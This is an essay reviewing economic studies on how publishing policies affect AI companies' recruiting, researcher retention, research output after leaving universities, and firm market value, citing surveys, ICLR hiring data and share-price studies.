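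*Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (Harvard Business Review, 2015) reports that the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to accept a job without publishing. However, 24% put no value on publishing, while some would not give it up at almost any price. The figures come from an article about whether Apple could attract top researchers while keeping their work secret.

Companies recruit disproportionately from the researchers who care least about publishing. Among the candidates most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give up publishing without asking for higher pay. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, had already found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and resources. Because these students had not yet started work, at least some of the difference between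 university and industry scientists probably comes from who chooses industry. The 2003 government survey of working scientists could not establish this.

The cost of a publishing ban depends on how much researchers' preferences vary. Suppose 100 researchers with these preferences are looking for jobs. A single secretive company could fill 20 posts without paying extra if it could identify the researchers who don't mind a ban. If several secretive companies together need 50 people, they must satisfy the median candidate, who wants 18% more pay. The cost of a ban therefore rises as more companies impose one, until so few employers allow publishing that researchers who mind a ban have no better option.

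By this reasoning, the few employers in Stern's sample that barred publishing should have found willing recruits cheaply. They may have paid more because they couldn't tell which recruits didn't care about publishing, or for some other reason.

The scientists a company most wants are often the ones who mind a ban on publishing. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those who trained at top universities, wanted more money than other candidates to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay where publishing was allowed. A company that lets these scientists publish therefore still pays them more than others, but less than it would if it banned publishing.

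An earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists found the same link between ability and wanting to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked them for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. They conclude that a firm can keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who care little about publishing, but those people may be less able. A firm that wants top scientists will probably have to let them publish.

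The life scientists also had different reasons for wanting to publish. According to *The Price of Silence* (2011), those who saw papers mainly as a way to improve their job prospects wanted a smaller premium to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. A company can more easily compensate the first group with money, because they wanted to publish partly to earn more.

All these answers are hypothetical, and a student can say she would turn down a salary without having to do it. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI researchers the same question. If the 18% held for them, it would be small compared with the differences in what AI companies can pay. A researcher with that preference would value $500,000 with publishing and $590,000 without it equally, so she would readily choose a closed lab offering $1 million over the $500,000 job. The most sought-after researchers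 may want much more than 18% to give up publishing, but they also receive the largest offers.

### Companies publish more when they recruit

Surveys of job seekers can't show whether companies act on these preferences. Ahmed examined 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the US AI industry in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*. "Appropriation" here means how a firm captures the profit from its own research and keeps others from taking it.

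A company that is expanding its AI research will both hire more people and write more papers, so comparing job advertisements with papers would prove little. Ahmed therefore used differences in how exposed firms were to AI. For example, if AI becomes much more useful to banks than to builders, banks will look for more AI staff even if both have the same attitude to publishing. Ahmed assumes that this exposure changes how many AI researchers a firm wants but has no direct effect on how much it publishes. On that assumption, if the more exposed firms publish more, their recruiting must be the reason.

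Ahmed found that recruiting raised the number of AI papers firms published, mostly in the fields where they wanted to hire. The link was stronger for jobs that required a doctorate, as one would expect if those applicants had more bargaining power.

The assumption is open to doubt. A bank with more use for AI will probably do more AI research and have more to publish, even if no applicant reads its papers. New recruits, especially those with doctorates, also write papers after they arrive. Ahmed's result fits the view that companies publish to recruit, but people they had already hired may have written some of the additional papers. The result also can't show that publishing attracts applicants, since a company may publish because its managers believe it does, even if they are wrong.

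Ahmed then used machine learning to estimate the papers' commercial value, and found that firms published work that was less commercially valuable. People who worry about helping rivals would recommend this balance between recruiting and secrecy.

This compromise works less well for the recruits a company wants most. A researcher who joins to improve the company's main product will work on its most valuable problems, and so will probably have the least chance to publish. The papers a candidate uses to judge the company may come from a team she won't join.

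### What an accepted paper does for its author

AI companies value people who have published. Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 150,000 computer science researchers to see who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. On average, 0.6% of the researchers working in universities moved to one of these firms each year. Publishing a paper at an AI conference raised the predicted chance of moving by about 0.8 percentage points, more than doubling it.

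That link could exist even if papers don't influence recruiters, since researchers who already want to work at Google may write more AI papers. Ideally, an economist would choose at random which papers to publish and see who got hired. ICLR's reviews offer a rough substitute because the conference releases the scores of both accepted and rejected papers, and decisions on papers with middling scores are partly luck.

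Miserocchi and colleagues started with about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and followed their jobs to 2023 through online professional profiles. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group:

1. They took authors who did not work at one of the six firms in the year before the conference.
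2. They measured how many of the accepted authors worked there in later years.
3. They did the same for the rejected authors.
4. They subtracted the rise among rejected authors from the rise among accepted ones.

If 12% of authors with accepted papers and 7% of those with rejected papers had moved to these firms after three years, the estimated effect of acceptance would be five percentage points. That estimate is correct only if the two groups would have moved at the same rate had the conference treated their papers alike.

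Accepted and rejected authors differed in the raw data. The most common score a paper received averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors, and accepted authors were more likely to have worked at a top firm a few years earlier. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in their scores, education, age, earlier papers and job history. After this adjustment, the two groups had the same record of working at top firms in the three years before the conference.

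Acceptance then raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The unadjusted estimate was 2.4 points, already 54% above the rate at which rejected authors moved. The effect varied with where the author had been working:

| Author's position in the year before the conference | Average rise in the chance of working at a top firm |
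|---|---|
| Any position outside the top firms | 4.4 points |
| Student or postdoc | 5.7 points |
| Another company | 4.2 points |
| University staff | About 2 points |

For students and postdocs, the effect had grown to 9.4 points by the third year. Employers know little else about people at that stage, so a paper accepted by expert reviewers carries more weight. Almost all of the lasting gain went to men. An accepted paper raised women's chances of a job at a top firm only briefly, but it made them about 7 points more likely to hold a tenure-track post one to two years later. The sample of students and postdocs included only 728 women, so the estimates for women are less precise.

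Companies also pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gives them a booth and lets them hold recruiting events. Among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for a sponsor within three years by about 10 percentage points. Most of that increase came from the six top firms, which sponsor the conference almost every year. For smaller sponsors, the gain was about 1 point in the first year. Miserocchi and colleagues found no increase for companies that had instead sponsored the conference a year earlier or later. Meeting people at the event therefore seems to help a little.

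The adjustment could balance only the qualities that Miserocchi and colleagues recorded. After it, accepted papers still had an average score 0.38 points higher than rejected ones, and accepted authors may have been stronger in ways that a recruiter would notice in an interview. However, the study probably understates the value of publishing compared with never publishing, because many rejected papers appear later at another conference. It also covers people who entered the market before the race that followed ChatGPT, and the six firms it treats as top firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

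For companies deciding whether to publish, the study's more important limitation is that it measures what employers want from researchers. The accepted authors were working at universities or other companies when they submitted, and the firms that hired them didn't need to have published anything. The results therefore can't show whether a student would choose Google over Apple because Google publishes more.

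Evidence that papers help people get good jobs indirectly supports Yann LeCun's argument that a publishing ban damages careers.

A direct test would compare job applications to a company before and after it changed its publishing rules, and make the same comparison for a similar company that kept its rules. Apple's 2016 policy change and Google DeepMind's 2025 embargo could both serve as test cases. But companies don't release records of who turned them down, and by 2025 most leading AI labs had restricted publishing, so few were left to compare DeepMind with.

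### Does publishing make people stay?

The ICLR results also suggest that letting employees publish can make them harder to keep. When an author at a smaller company had a paper accepted, her chance of moving to one of the six top firms rose by about 4 percentage points, though this estimate is less certain than the one for students. A start-up that pays for research and lets its staff publish also helps larger companies see whom to recruit.

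A company can reduce the risk of losing researchers to competitors by keeping their work secret, because a competitor can't easily identify the person behind an unpublished result. But secrecy may make recruiting harder. A company would gain most by promising recruits that they can publish and then restricting them after they join. Researchers who move to the top firms publish much less afterwards, whether or not the companies intend this.

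At the top firms, publishing seems to make little difference to whether people stay. About 94% of researchers at these firms were still at one of them a year later, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing an AI paper changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. However, they counted a move from Google to Meta as staying, so they could have missed the departures that would worry Google most. Researchers who published were slightly more likely to leave for a university, although fewer than 1% a year did.

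Whether a researcher stays at a company may depend more on why she wants to publish than on whether she can. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, found that some life scientists publish in order to move to better-paid jobs. Such a scientist might accept a lower salary at a company that allows papers, then ask for more or leave once her papers have made her well known. The company would get only a few years of her work at the lower salary. A researcher who wants to advance science may have a better reason to stay.

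An article on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, describes a study with similar findings about executives. Companies that more often disclosed their early-stage research lost more top executives. Such disclosures show competitors which executives have rare skills. A good paper could draw recruiters to its authors in the same way, though the study looked at executives rather than researchers, and the disclosures were not necessarily papers.

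### The departures from Google DeepMind

DeepMind offers recent but imperfect evidence that publishing limits can drive researchers away. After it tightened its rules in 2025, some staff feared that the limits would harm their careers. Nicholas Carlini, a prominent researcher, had already left because getting papers approved had become too hard.

A much larger wave of departures followed in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and in the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. In early August, Jeff Dean's departure became public on the same day that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman.

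Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current and one former DeepMind employees about the departures. They blamed aggressive recruiting by cash-rich rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in AI companies before they went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burned out.

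Nolan's article doesn't list limits on publishing among the reasons for the exodus. The employees were willing to give reasons other than money, including weak leadership, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned publicly over Google's contract with the US military. If limits on publishing had been a main cause, at least one of them would probably have said so.

Where the researchers went also suggests that publishing mattered less to them than pay and prospects. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the methods behind their best models secret, so someone who left Google mainly to publish work on large language models would have gained little by joining either company. In response to the departures, Google gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses, which suggests its managers also thought money was the problem.

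This evidence is limited because Nolan's sources were four anonymous employees, who were partly guessing at other people's reasons. The article also focuses on famous researchers, and a Nobel laureate doesn't need another paper to change jobs. An embargo would harm junior researchers most, but their departures rarely make the news. It may also have kept some applicants from joining DeepMind, and they wouldn't appear in accounts of why staff left.

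## What changes when a researcher moves from university to company

AI researchers who leave universities for companies publish much less afterwards, including those hired largely for their papers. Two large studies found this using different data, but neither could determine why.

The move has become more common. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 2.2% of AI researchers at US universities left for industry each year at the start of the 2010s, and 3.4% did by the early 2020s. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones. Pay is an obvious attraction. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

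### Papers, patents and pay

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved from one academic job to another. They matched researchers by age, field and year, and followed them from three years before the move to three years after. Comparing people who left universities with people who stayed would mislead, because people who change jobs may be more ambitious or less happy than their colleagues.

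They studied lasting moves between 2004 and 2018, in which a researcher spent at least four years in universities and then at least four outside them. They left out the year before each move, when people looking for a job may already be working differently.

Three years after moving to industry, researchers were writing 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the comparison group's. They had 530% more patents. The last column below applies each estimated change to the average before the move.

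| | Before the move | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing a paper in a given year | 65% | about 35% |
| Papers per year | 2.1 | about 0.7 |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 4% | about 10% |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | about 0.4 |

The rise in patents looks enormous because these researchers had hardly patented anything at university. They averaged 0.06 patents a year, or about one every 17 years. A 530% increase raised that to roughly one every two and a half years. Over the same period, they published about 1.35 fewer papers a year, or about four fewer for each extra patent.

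The patent estimate is also imprecise because so few people had any patents. Its margin of error runs from about 2 to about 18 times as many patents, while the margin for papers runs only from 57% to 71% fewer.

These figures also imply that at most about 45% of the researchers who moved had a paper or patent in a given year, compared with at least 65% before the move. Outsiders could learn little about what the rest did that year.

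AI researchers who moved from a university to a company saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to those who moved to another university. For scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%. People who change universities usually get a raise too, so the 63% is the additional raise from moving to industry.

Before their colleagues left for industry, those who stayed in academia had been writing 3.4 papers a year, compared with 2.1 for those who left, and earning about 50% more. These differences matter less because the method compares changes rather than levels, and the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move. But many of those who left may have held low-paid temporary posts, so part of their raise may have come from leaving those posts rather than from joining industry.

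### Moves to the largest technology firms

Akcigit and colleagues count even hospitals as industry, so their results are not specific to the leading AI companies. Miserocchi and colleagues looked only at moves to the six large firms in their ICLR study, which include Alphabet and Meta. They compared these recruits with computer scientists who took tenure-track posts, following about 30,000 people from five years before the move to five years after.

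Before the move, the researchers hired by companies had published in AI and closely related subjects at nearly twice the rate of the future professors. Afterward their output dropped and stayed low, while the professors' output dipped and then grew again. By the fifth year, the recruits' output had fallen by 0.28 papers a year relative to the professors', a loss equal to 57% of the 0.50 papers a year the recruits had averaged before moving.

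The 57% figure compares changes in output, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher at Google published 57% less than a professor. Suppose she goes from 0.50 papers a year to 0.30, while a new professor goes from 0.40 to 0.48. Her output fell by 0.20 and the professor's rose by 0.08, so the method estimates that joining Google reduced her output by 0.28 papers a year, although she still publishes more than half as much as the professor.

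These averages are far below the two papers a year in the other study because Miserocchi and colleagues count only papers at 89 major computer science conferences. The size of the fall is nevertheless nearly the same in both studies.

AI papers fell by 46% and papers in other areas of computer science by 65%. The largest drop, about 87%, was in a group of subjects that includes security, computational biology and how people interact with computers. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that as researchers in security and robotics move to companies, fewer independent experts will be left to check whether new systems are safe.

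### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas each year because researchers choose top firms over academic positions. By the fifth year, each recruit was publishing 0.099 fewer AI papers and 0.183 fewer papers in other areas a year. Dividing the totals by these figures gives about 10,600 to 10,800 researchers, each publishing about one fewer AI paper every ten years.

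The estimate that 1,050 AI papers are missing each year because researchers move to companies may be too high. Researchers who hope to join a top firm may publish more than usual while they are trying to get in, in which case their output would have fallen somewhat wherever they went. If a third of the measured fall were a return to normal, for example, about 700 papers would be missing each year.

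The estimate could also be too low. Before the move, the recruits' output had been rising faster than the future professors', and it might have kept doing so at a university. The method assumes that it would have grown at the professors' slower pace.

University jobs are limited, so if all these researchers had wanted tenure-track posts, many would have taken posts that went to somebody else, and the public would have lost that person's papers instead. Counting papers author by author can also count one paper several times. If three co-authors all join Google and drop a project, adding up their individual records gives three missing papers, but readers have lost only one. For both reasons, 1,050 seems too high an estimate of the papers the public lost to these six firms. However, the estimate leaves out every other company.

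### Fewer papers, but are they better?

A researcher who writes half as many papers may still contribute as much if the remaining ones are better. Miserocchi and colleagues found some support for this in AI. Five years after the move, a recruit's yearly chance of publishing an AI paper in the top tenth by citations had risen by half, though from only 0.8%. In other areas of computer science, the equivalent chance fell by about a quarter. Recruits also became less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited.

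Other evidence is less favorable to companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured moves between universities and industry and, according to Miserocchi and colleagues, found that citations rose only temporarily after a move to industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and three colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open index of research papers. It found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their later work tended to be less novel and have less impact.

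Some of that decline might have happened anyway. Companies often recruit researchers just after an unusually successful paper, and their next few papers are likely to be more ordinary wherever they work.

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time. At top AI conferences, papers with a company author received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of this gap arose because companies attract stronger researchers. To partly account for this, Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with a company team and with a university team. The company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, after allowing for differences between fields.

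Yue argues that companies supply data, computing power and engineers that universities lack, but also steer researchers towards subjects the company cares about. Working with a company made researchers more likely to write about language processing and less likely to write about problems in medicine, biochemistry or physics.

One of Yue's examples is the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who moved from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013. Two years later, he and his colleagues posted a paper on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. The work continued his academic research and could also make Google's models cheaper to run. The conference he submitted it to rejected it, but by 2023 the paper had more than 14,000 citations.

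A researcher with both a university job and a company job still has academic reasons to publish, and her company has agreed to the arrangement. Yue's result may therefore not hold for someone who leaves academia completely. It also concerns citations per paper, so the number of papers could still have fallen sharply.

### Are the best academics the best company researchers?

Companies choose many of these recruits by their papers, which makes sense only if people who do well in universities also do well in companies. Boudou (2025) tested this in *Not All That Glitters is Gold*, using earnings to measure the productivity of 22,609 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 1970 and 2013.

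Nobody can observe what a professor would have earned at a company, so Boudou estimated it. In years when companies hired heavily in a field, more graduates went into industry, for reasons that probably had little to do with their ability. Boudou compared similar people who graduated in strong and weak hiring years to predict what each would have earned in either sector.

The correlation between the two predictions was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone in the top half for academic productivity had a 62% chance of being in the top half for industrial productivity, compared with 50% by luck. The correlation was 0.34 in computer science and mathematics, but only 0.11 in engineering. When Boudou measured academic productivity by publications instead of earnings, the overall correlation fell to 0.19. It also weakened over time, from 0.39 for people who graduated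 before 1980 to 0.23 for those who graduated after 2010.

An executive at a large technology company told Boudou that it needed scientists who could move fast and deliver results, not "brilliant thinkers". Companies later laid off a larger share of the people they hired in subjects where academic success was a poor guide to industrial success.

Earnings are an imperfect measure of research ability, because companies also pay people for managing others and bargaining well. Nearly all these graduates also started work before the AI hiring boom, and a lab that does long-term research may need much the same skills as a university. Even so, the low correlation means that a researcher can publish far less while becoming more valuable to the company.

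### Why they publish less

Researchers who move to companies may already care less about publishing. Roach and Sauermann found a weaker taste for science among doctoral students who preferred industry. Boudou, looking at whole careers, found that scientists with high potential in industry also tended to have weaker preferences for academic work, and needed a smaller raise to leave it.

But self-selection does not easily explain why the fall in publishing comes after the move. Both studies of job moves compare each researcher with her own earlier record, and people who had never cared about papers should have written few at university. Yet the top firms' recruits had written more than the future professors. Self-selection can explain the fall only if many recruits had published because their careers required it and stopped once their careers no longer did. This is plausible, since Sauermann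 and Roach found life scientists who saw papers mainly as a way to get better jobs.

Some company researchers keep their taste for science. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of industrial scientists and engineers to their papers and patents, and found that those with the strongest taste for science produced more novel and influential patents. Aaron Hertzmann, who left a professorship at the University of Toronto for the software company Adobe, argues that company labs should publish, partly because publishing matters so much to him.

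Alternatively, the company may refuse its recruits permission to publish or give them work that produces nothing publishable. Nicholas Carlini's resignation from DeepMind is the clearest evidence of refused permission, but joining the company had not stopped him from publishing. The obstacle came later, when the company tightened its rules.

Rules like those cannot explain most of the fall in the two studies. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves only up to 2018, and Miserocchi and colleagues needed five years of data after each move, so they could not have included later ones either. Google and Facebook were still encouraging papers then, although Apple banned them until the end of 2016. Work assignments are a more likely cause. The rise in patents suggests that many recruits were still inventing, but for their employer. Miserocchi and colleagues also suspect that most of the fall in AI papers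 comes from research the firms kept private. They found the smallest fall in language processing, where they think computing power and data gave firms an advantage over universities.

Researchers may also hold back without being told to. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company.

A researcher's own aims may also change. Ilya Sutskever, who moved to Google with Hinton in 2013 and later co-founded OpenAI, regretted OpenAI's early openness by 2023. He may have changed his mind about the risks of AI, but he was also chief scientist of a company that wanted to keep its lead over competitors.

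Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who gave up a tenured post at Harvard for Google in 2010, wrote on his blog that he loved being able to write code all day, on much larger problems than any university could offer him. Welsh did not work on AI, but he had already started at Google when he wrote this, so the job may have changed what he wanted. Public accounts like this come mostly from well-known people, who choose which reasons to give, and few of them are likely to say that they stopped writing papers because their employer didn't pay them to.

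### How to tell the explanations apart

A company's review records, which companies don't release, would be the most direct evidence of whether it restricts publication. If researchers submit as many drafts as they did at university and managers block most of them, the company is causing the drop in publications. If they submit hardly any, the drop must come from their assignments or their own wishes.

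Changes in company rules can partly show how an employer affects researchers' publishing. Economists could count the papers by people who already worked at Apple when it lifted its publishing ban in 2016, leaving out new recruits because the new rule may have attracted people who cared more about publishing. A quick rise would suggest that the ban had been holding back researchers who wanted to publish. Economists could also look for a fall in papers after Google DeepMind introduced its embargo in 2025, although a six-month delay would at first lower the count even if nobody had stopped writing.

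Researchers who return to universities could show whether a change of aims lasts. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry five years later, which suggests that a sizeable minority went back. Their comparison of papers and patents excludes those who returned. If researchers who go back soon publish as much as they did before leaving, the company or its incentives probably caused the drop in their publishing. However, those who go back may be the ones who missed publishing most.

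Identifying self-selection would require surveying the same researchers before and after they move, to see whether those who join companies already ranked publishing low at university or whether their aims changed after they arrived. The first survey would have to come before they start looking for jobs, because a researcher who expects to join a secretive company may already be persuading herself that papers don't matter.

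## Can the return on publishing be measured?

Researchers who join companies write fewer papers, but most large AI companies still pay for some. Nobody has a good figure for what the companies get in return. Economists have related company papers to share prices, takeover prices and how companies behave when they get less attention from investors, but each approach also picks up effects that have little to do with publishing.

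### Why the return is hard to isolate

Much of the gain arrives long after the company has paid for the work. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018) that the scientific papers companies cite in their patents were about ten years old on average. By the time a product reaches customers, the researchers may work elsewhere, and accountants can't easily trace its sales to a paper from a decade ago.

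A few projects account for most of the value. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of Science*, patents that build directly on scientific papers are worth 26% more on average than others in the same technology, but they are also more likely to be extremely valuable or nearly worthless. Suppose a lab runs 50 projects at $2 million each. One returns $150 million and the other 49 return $1 million each, so the lab spends $100 million and gets back $199 million. Without the successful project, it would have spent $98 million and got back $49 million. An evaluation a year before that success would have shown a loss, and the company might have closed the lab.

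Financial success can also lead to more papers, because a profitable company can afford more researchers. Arora and colleagues found that the firms in their sample that published were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more on research and development. Papers and profits could therefore rise together simply because the profits paid for the papers.

The hardest problem is separating the return on publishing research from the return on the research itself. If a lab finds a way to cut the cost of running a model by $10 million a year, the company saves that money whether or not anyone writes a paper. The return on publishing is only what the paper adds, such as extra recruits or help from outsiders, minus whatever rivals gain from it. Company accounts rarely show how much of the R&D budget went to research, so economists often count papers instead, and their results mostly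 measure the value of doing research rather than of publishing it.

### What investors pay for papers

*Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* (Simeth and Cincera, 2015) avoids the long wait for results by using share prices, since investors react to news at once and try to anticipate future profits. It measures Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. If a company's shares and debts are worth $300 million and its accounts list $100 million of assets, its Q is 3. The gap between the two values reflects things the accounts leave out, including knowledge.

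One study covered 1,739 listed US firms in high-technology industries from 1996 to 2006. It counted each firm's papers as a running stock in which every paper loses 15% of its weight each year, so a firm that published ten papers last year and ten this year has 18.5 from those two years. It then divided this stock by a stock of R&D spending built in the same way.

One more paper per million dollars of R&D was associated with a Q about 10% higher, and one more patent per million with a Q about 9% higher. A firm with an R&D stock of $50 million would need 50 more papers to add one per million dollars, so each paper would be associated with roughly 0.2% more value.

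Simeth and Cincera also tried to separate doing science from publishing it. They calculated the share of each firm's patents that cited scientific literature, which a firm could raise by using science well without publishing anything. Firms whose patents all cited science had a Q about 11% higher than firms whose patents never did. This premium shrank to 4%, and was no longer statistically significant, once they accounted for how many of each firm's papers appeared in leading journals. Firms that published only in leading journals had a Q about 12% higher than firms that never published in them.

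Simeth and Cincera interpret this as a reward for taking part in the scientific community, which brings contacts and recruits. However, they say they can't entirely rule out that companies get into leading journals because their research is better, and that the patent measure misses some of that quality. They also found a positive link when they followed the same firms over time, but advise caution about that test, partly because a high share price may lead a firm to spend more on research.

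The results differed by industry and were worst for the one closest to AI. Among makers of scientific and medical instruments, firms with more papers were worth more. In information and communication technology, the link was slightly negative and not statistically significant, although patents based on science were associated with higher value. Simeth and Cincera conclude that spillovers outweigh the benefits of publishing in this industry. The insignificant estimate is weak support for that conclusion, but it gives AI companies no evidence of a premium for publishing either. The industries they include in this group are also hardware businesses, such as semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, and their data end more than a decade before the transformer paper.

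### The falling value of company science

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied how the value of a company's science had changed. They linked 452,297 papers to more than 4,000 listed US companies between 1980 and 2006, and compared each company with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as one always being richer than another.

Their estimate for companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s works like this:

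1. In the first decade, a company with 1% more papers in its stock was worth about 0.06% more.
2. The average company in this group was worth $4.2 billion and had a stock of 286 papers. So 0.06% of its value was about $2.5 million, and 1% of its papers was about 2.9.
3. Dividing one by the other gives about $900,000 per paper.
4. By the end of the second decade, 1% more papers went with only 0.02% more value, or about $295,000 per paper.

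The study weighted papers by citations, so a "paper" here means one with about the average number of citations. The value of patents did not fall over the period.

The same companies also published about 25% fewer papers each decade. They might have cut back because research had become less useful to them or because it had become more expensive. Arora and colleagues reasoned that if research had only become more expensive, the knowledge a company already had should have become more valuable, just as existing houses gain value when building costs rise. It became less valuable, so they think the main cause was that research had become less useful.

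They checked this against the prices in 26,884 company takeovers. In the earlier half of the period, a target with 1% more papers sold for about 0.17% more. In the later half, papers brought no premium, while patents still did. The check is useful because managers set these prices, and a buyer should still pay for a good lab even if it plans to stop the lab from publishing. But it depends on few cases, since only 836 of the targets had published anything.

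Science had not become less useful to inventors. Companies' patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, and the papers they cited were no older. Arora and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that large companies could now buy inventions from start-ups and universities instead of making their own, and that tougher competition had made it harder to profit from research. IBM's record is consistent with a shift from science to inventions. The company published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

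The data stop before the AI boom, and the decline may not have continued. Rotolo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether companies are publishing less, because publishing has grown in some industries and research areas. Arora and colleagues use papers to measure a company's scientific ability, so a manager can't take $295,000 as the gain from approving one more paper.

### Who uses the research

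A company's science can lose value because the company uses less of it or because its rivals use more. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, separated these causes by checking whose patents cite a company's papers. A citation in the company's own patents means it is using its research, while one in a rival's patents means a competitor is using it.

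Their theory has two competing firms, one of which does research that both can use. The first firm gains from doing more research as long as

saving on its own inventions > cost of the research + profit lost to the rival's inventions.

Suppose a project costs $3 million and saves the company $5 million in product development. If a rival uses the results to take $1 million of the company's profit, the project still nets $1 million. If the rival takes $4 million, the company loses $2 million, even though the research is equally good.

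A 2020 version of the paper tested this on 3,807 US manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015. A company's papers were associated with a higher market value when its own patents used them and a lower one when rivals' patents did. Companies also published more when they used the science themselves and less when rivals used it. Both kinds of use grew over the period, but rivals' use grew faster, which may help explain why companies shifted from research to development. In 2018, only about a fifth of the $337 billion that US businesses spent on R&D went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

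Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center invented the graphical user interface, the screen of windows and icons that Apple and Microsoft turned into products. They also developed the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, and for a time the income from such inventions covered the lab's costs.

On its own, the finding favours secrecy, since a company can use its research without publishing it. But Arora and colleagues did not estimate the value of the recruits or outside help that publishing can attract, so the finding covers only part of the decision whether to publish.

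They also don't claim that rivals' use of a company's science causes the loss in value. In one test, they used tax credits that led rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to the company's papers. This makes a causal link more plausible, although a rival with a tax credit could also hurt the company in ways unrelated to the company's science.

The method would also miss much of what happens in AI. OpenAI could build its GPT models on Google's transformer without filing a patent that cited the paper, and the count would then leave out Google's loss. The sample excludes businesses such as internet search because it contains only manufacturers.

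### When analysts stop following a company

To measure the effect of publishing alone, economists need companies that change how much they publish without changing their research. Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim came closest to finding such companies in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (2024).

Brokerages employ analysts who write reports on listed companies for investors. When two brokerages merge, they usually don't need two analysts on the same company, and when one closes, its reports stop. A company can therefore lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Baruffaldi and colleagues found 43 such mergers and closures between 2000 and 2010, affecting 760 US companies that did R&D. They used difference-in-differences to compare these companies with others, from three years before each event to three years after.

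The affected companies lost about one analyst each, from an average of 16. The gap between the prices at which investors would buy and sell their shares also widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a company is worth. The companies then published 10.5% to 12.6% more papers than they otherwise would have, or one or two more a year for the median company, which had published 11 the year before.

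The companies that published more did not spend more on R&D, apply for noticeably more patents or hire more scientists. Most likely, they released research they would otherwise have kept private, or wrote up work they would have left unwritten. The study's main strength is that publishing changed while the research stayed roughly constant.

Only some companies reacted. Those that were short of cash published up to 23.5% more, while those with easy access to money showed no clear change. Companies that relied heavily on patents published up to 23% more, presumably because a patent protected the idea after the paper came out. The location of a company's headquarters also seems to have mattered. Papers rose by about 16% in states that don't enforce agreements barring employees from joining competitors, but did not clearly rise in states that do. Secrecy protects less where staff can take what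 they know to a rival, so companies there give up less by publishing.

An AI start-up that needs investors resembles the companies that reacted. A rich company like Google does not, so it shouldn't expect the same benefit from reassuring investors, though it may have other reasons to publish.

The study shows that managers expected papers to help with investors, but it gives only weak evidence that they were right. In a separate comparison, Baruffaldi and colleagues found that in months when a company published more than usual, Google searches for its share symbol were 1.0% higher, news articles 1.1% higher and searches on Bloomberg's financial terminals 2.8% higher. Those figures are for a large rise in publishing, roughly from two papers a month to seven.

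IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them*, an article from Wehrheim's business school, attributes the extra attention to the papers. That may be right, since Wehrheim says peer review gives investors "essentially an audited document." But this part of the evidence doesn't come from the brokerage closures, and a company may release a paper in the same month as a product that attracts attention on its own. Even if the papers caused all the extra attention, nobody has worked out how much money a 1% rise in searches brings in.

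### Hiring the students of leading AI scientists

The most AI-specific evidence is about hiring. In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced more than 30,000 of their students and postdocs, about 22,000 of them in the United States. They counted how many of these people each publicly listed US company had hired over the years and compared that count with the company's output, allowing for its equipment, staff and R&D spending.

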